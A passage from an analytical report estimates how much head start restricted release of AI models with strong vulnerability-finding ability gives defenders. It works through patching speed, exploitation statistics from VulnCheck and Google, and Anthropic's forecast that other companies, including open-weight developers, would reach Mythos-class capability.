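Commey warns that a gap between release dates is not the same as λ. Some attackers will be faster because they can steal an approved account or misuse a rival's closed model, while others will be slower because they still need to choose a target and carry out the attack. Hardware can also be an obstacle. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, though an attacker who cannot afford them can pay to use such a model on someone else's machines. With these cautions, a gap of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a λ between about 3 and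 1.7, so the worked case's value of 2 is reasonable.

### How soon defenders are protected

μ reflects the time it takes both to write a patch and to install it. If each step takes three months, cutting the writing time to one month still leaves a total of four months.

Anthropic's totals allow a rough estimate of how long the first step takes for open-source software. It had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, and by November 2 it knew of 629 patches across all its reports, including later ones. Even if every one of those patches was for a flaw reported by May 22, maintainers had patched only 39% of the early reports after more than five months. At a constant rate, that implies an average of at least 11 months to patch a flaw, or a μ of about 1, not counting the time users take to install the patch.

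That estimate is probably too pessimistic for serious flaws, because the early reports may have included duplicates and false alarms. FreeBSD patched Carlini's flaw within a month, and the large firms in Mosk's study kept up their usual repair speed. If the window never closed, a firm that can protect itself in a month (μ = 12) would finish before attackers with λ = 2 in 86% of cases, compared with 33% for a volunteer project whose users need a year (μ = 1).

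Installation is harder to observe, but attackers' choice of targets gives some indication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws that attackers were first known to use in the first half of the year. The time from a flaw's publication to its first known use was:

| Time since publication | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet published | 2 | 0.4% |
| Less than a day | 114 | 23.0% |
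| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 days to a year | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

About 30% of the flaws had been public for more than a year. Most of these presumably had patches, so attackers were still finding enough unpatched machines to make old flaws worth using. For the 23% that attackers used within a day, installing a patch quickly would often have been too late. In those cases, defenders would have had to find and fix the flaw before anyone published it, which early access to a model is meant to make possible.

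Administrators also have more patches to install than before. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual report on security breaches, describes a significant increase in the number of flaws that the US government lists as urgent because attackers already use them. A post of the same title on Tenable's forum (scaveza, 2026) adds that organisations were repairing flaws more slowly while attackers were exploiting them faster. A better model could reduce μ if the additional flaws it finds lengthen every administrator's queue.

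One remedy is to choose better which patches to install first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should consider not only a flaw's severity score but also whether attackers are using it, whether their systems are exposed and how much harm a breach would do. Another remedy is to coordinate repairs. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-assisted findings and passes them to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

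If attackers are 4 to 7 months behind, these rough estimates would give defenders who need a year a 25% to 37% chance of finishing first under the formula, even if the developer never released the model. Defenders who need three months would have a 57% to 70% chance.

### Whether attackers are exploiting more flaws

A head start is meant to reduce harm, and the number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of that. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by November 13. Another count, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The records that credit Anthropic are less than half a per cent of the total, so most of this searching happened without Mythos or outside Anthropic's own reporting. More records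 can be good news if they mean that defenders are repairing old flaws and users install the patches.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records at 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers exploited a similar share of the flaws found with AI tools, 14 of 1,061. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* also finds that attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, compared with 194 in the first half of 2025 and 196 in the first half of 2024. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher concludes that AI was, for now, helping people who look for flaws more than those who exploit them.

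The count of about 200 is more reassuring than the falling percentage. A percentage falls whenever researchers publish many harmless flaws, even if attacks stay constant, and it can also hide an increase. Cornelißen reports that the exploited share was steady at about 1.4% in November. If that was true of all 100,222 records, attackers had used about 1,400 flaws, nearly three times the number for the first half of the year. If the article was repeating the earlier figure, the 1.4% doesn't cover the autumn.

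Google's data from later in the year point to more attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the increase at almost 100%, presumably against a different baseline.

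The two companies use different catalogues, whose counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 and put the US government's list at 82. A trend within one catalogue is therefore more informative than a comparison between two, though even a consistent trend can reflect better detection. None of the counts measures damage, since a flaw that lets criminals shut down a hospital counts the same as one in an obscure website plug-in.

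Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning serious, already published flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in zero-days. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the unpatched and patched versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws. A head start cannot do much about this, because defenders still have to install each published patch before attackers use it to build an attack, and attackers may need only a weaker model than the one that found the flaw.

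These figures cannot show whether restricting Mythos prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many there would have been after an open release in April. They also do not cover what happens after the head start ends, since the first-half data and Google's data both stop before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became available. If easy access to such a model leads to many more attacks, the increase will begin to appear in the data for late 2026 and 2027.

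### Anthropic's forecast, six months later

On June 2 Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark passed on December 2, and the 12-month mark is June 2, 2027.

OpenAI's progress supports the prediction about ability. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits later that month, and the two Astra models have since gone further than Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. Because OpenAI's public models have safeguards, OpenAI's progress does not support the warning about unprotected release.

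Moonshot's success supports both parts of the forecast. Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, so an open model that matches it in attacking networks probably counts as Mythos-class for that skill. Moonshot promised the weights about five months after the forecast, slightly sooner than Anthropic's range. The model also did not refuse AISI's requests, which was already normal for open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the offensive security tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

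In early December, the forecast's "many" companies had not yet caught up. Outside tests gave strong evidence that two companies besides Anthropic had, one with closed models and one with open weights. Anthropic never defined "Mythos-class" precisely, and Kimi K3.1 Pro might fall short of it in writing exploits. The forecast was right about the direction and slightly too cautious about the first open release, but it will be fully right only if more companies catch up by June 2027.

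If the open weights appeared on schedule, the first Glasswing partners had about seven months before anyone could download a model that could attack networks about as well as Mythos. The 150 or so organisations that joined in June had at most five months. Another such period has already begun, because no open model has matched the Astra results. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.
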